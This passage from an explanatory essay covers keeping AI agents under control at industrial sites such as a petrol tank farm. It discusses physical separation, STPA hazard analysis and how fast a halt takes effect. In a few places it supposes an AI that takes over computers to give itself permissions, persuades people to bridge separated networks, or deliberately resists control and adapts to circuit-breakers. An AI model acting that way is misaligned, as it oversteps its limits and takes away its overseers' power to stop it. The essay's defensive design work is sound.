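That result favours physical separation for the most dangerous commands. A software permission is only as reliable as the computers that enforce it, and a model that can take over those computers may be able to give itself the permission. It cannot use a cable that does not exist or open a pipe that someone has blanked off. But the test used a company network rather than a plant, and real defenders might have interfered, so it does not show that permissions are useless. They still prevent ordinary mistakes, including the deleted firewall logs, and defeating them takes an intruder longer and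 leaves more traces.

People can undermine separation by connecting networks for convenience, carrying files across by hand, or following instructions in a persuasive message. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that a very capable AI might still try to persuade people, but regards forcing it to rely on such uncertain methods as progress, because there is a real chance that they will fail or be detected. He recommends human-operated physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, and hardware that checks for cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous machine can act.

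Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that the best defences seldom involve the model alone. They recommend limiting what an AI system can command, what it can connect to and how much damage could follow. At a tank farm, this would mean letting an agent read levels and propose deliveries through software, while a person at the site turns a key before the inlet valve gets power. The key makes every delivery a little less convenient, so it is most worthwhile for large tanks.

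### Unsafe commands when nothing is broken

Two approvers can each do their jobs correctly and still allow an accident. Suppose a tank has room for 1,000 cubic metres, and two AI agents each ask to deliver 600 from different pipelines. Each request goes to its own approver, which sees from an accurate gauge that there is enough room and approves. The two deliveries total 1,200 cubic metres, so 200 spill.

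Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment on separately written programs, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control, not only of reliable parts. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe its four steps, which for the tank would be roughly as follows:

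1. Name the losses to prevent, such as deaths in a fire, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as petrol above the rim.
2. Draw every controller, the commands it gives and the information it gets back. People and managers count as controllers too.
3. Ask of each command when giving it, or not giving it, would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including cases in which every part works as designed.

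The third step uses four standard questions, which work for approvals as well as for valves:

| Kind of unsafe command | An approver of tank deliveries |
|---|---|
| A needed command is missing | Nobody orders the inlet closed when the tank is full |
| A command is unsafe in the circumstances | The approver allows a delivery for which there is no room |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The approver relies on a level reading from an hour ago |
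| A command lasts too long or stops too soon | An approval for one delivery remains valid for the next |

In the example, the analysis would reveal that neither approver knows what the other decided. A shared record that reserves space for each approved delivery would fix this. But an error in that record could mislead both approvers, so the tank should keep its separate trip.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to loss of control of AI, where people can no longer keep a system within safe limits. They listed ways this could happen in a simple control loop and tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The list does not yet cover groups of agents, and they leave open whether it would work for AI much more capable than people. That doubt is reasonable because the analyst has to list the commands a controller can give, and an agent that can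 write its own programs has no fixed set of commands.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to study AI coding agents inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. The study found rules on who could expand an agent's use but no named person responsible for restricting it. Reviewers checked each change to the code, but nobody was clearly responsible for the combined effect of many small changes. The companies may have such people without mentioning them publicly, and other analysts might have diagrammed the company differently. STPA is good for finding a missing safeguard, and the joint guidance of May 2026 recommends it, but it gives no probabilities, so an owner cannot use it to determine whether two approvers are enough.

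### Halting in time

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control partly by time. People have lost control if they cannot restrain, reverse or stop what an AI is doing before serious harm occurs. One weakness they point to is a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent giving one command a second would give 1,800.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a computing job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast for a company that runs a great many jobs. OpenAI built it for its own computers, not for industrial plants, but it makes a useful comparison. In the earlier example of a tank that fills at 5 centimetres a minute, the delays would add up as follows:

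| Stage | Time | Rise in the level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring notices the problem | 30 minutes | 150 cm |
| The halt takes effect | 35 seconds | 3 cm |
| The valve closes, letting in half the full flow on average | 4 minutes | 10 cm |

Nearly all the danger here comes from noticing late rather than from the halt itself. A local monitor that checked the level every minute needed a margin of only 25 centimetres, including an allowance for sensor error.

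Stopping the AI also does not stop the flow of petrol. If the inlet valve is open when the AI is halted, it stays open because nothing commands it to close. The halt order should therefore transfer control of the valve to the simple controller, which closes it.

For faster processes, 35 seconds is far too long. An electronic lock opens almost at once, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. The Taum Sauk reservoir lost an average of about 126,000 cubic metres every 35 seconds after it burst, and no command could have slowed it. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could outpace human decisions, and he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that shut down a reactor or suspend trading on a stock exchange. These suit accidents best, because an AI that was deliberately resisting control might adapt to them. For that case, he proposes planned steps of increasing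 severity.

Oversight has to be faster than the AI only when the AI can act before getting approval. If a release needs approval beforehand, the approver can take an hour, because the material stays in the tank until then. This is the main reason to keep a human approver for releases, even though humans are slow. Commands that make the plant safer, such as closing an inlet or starting emergency cooling, should need no approval.
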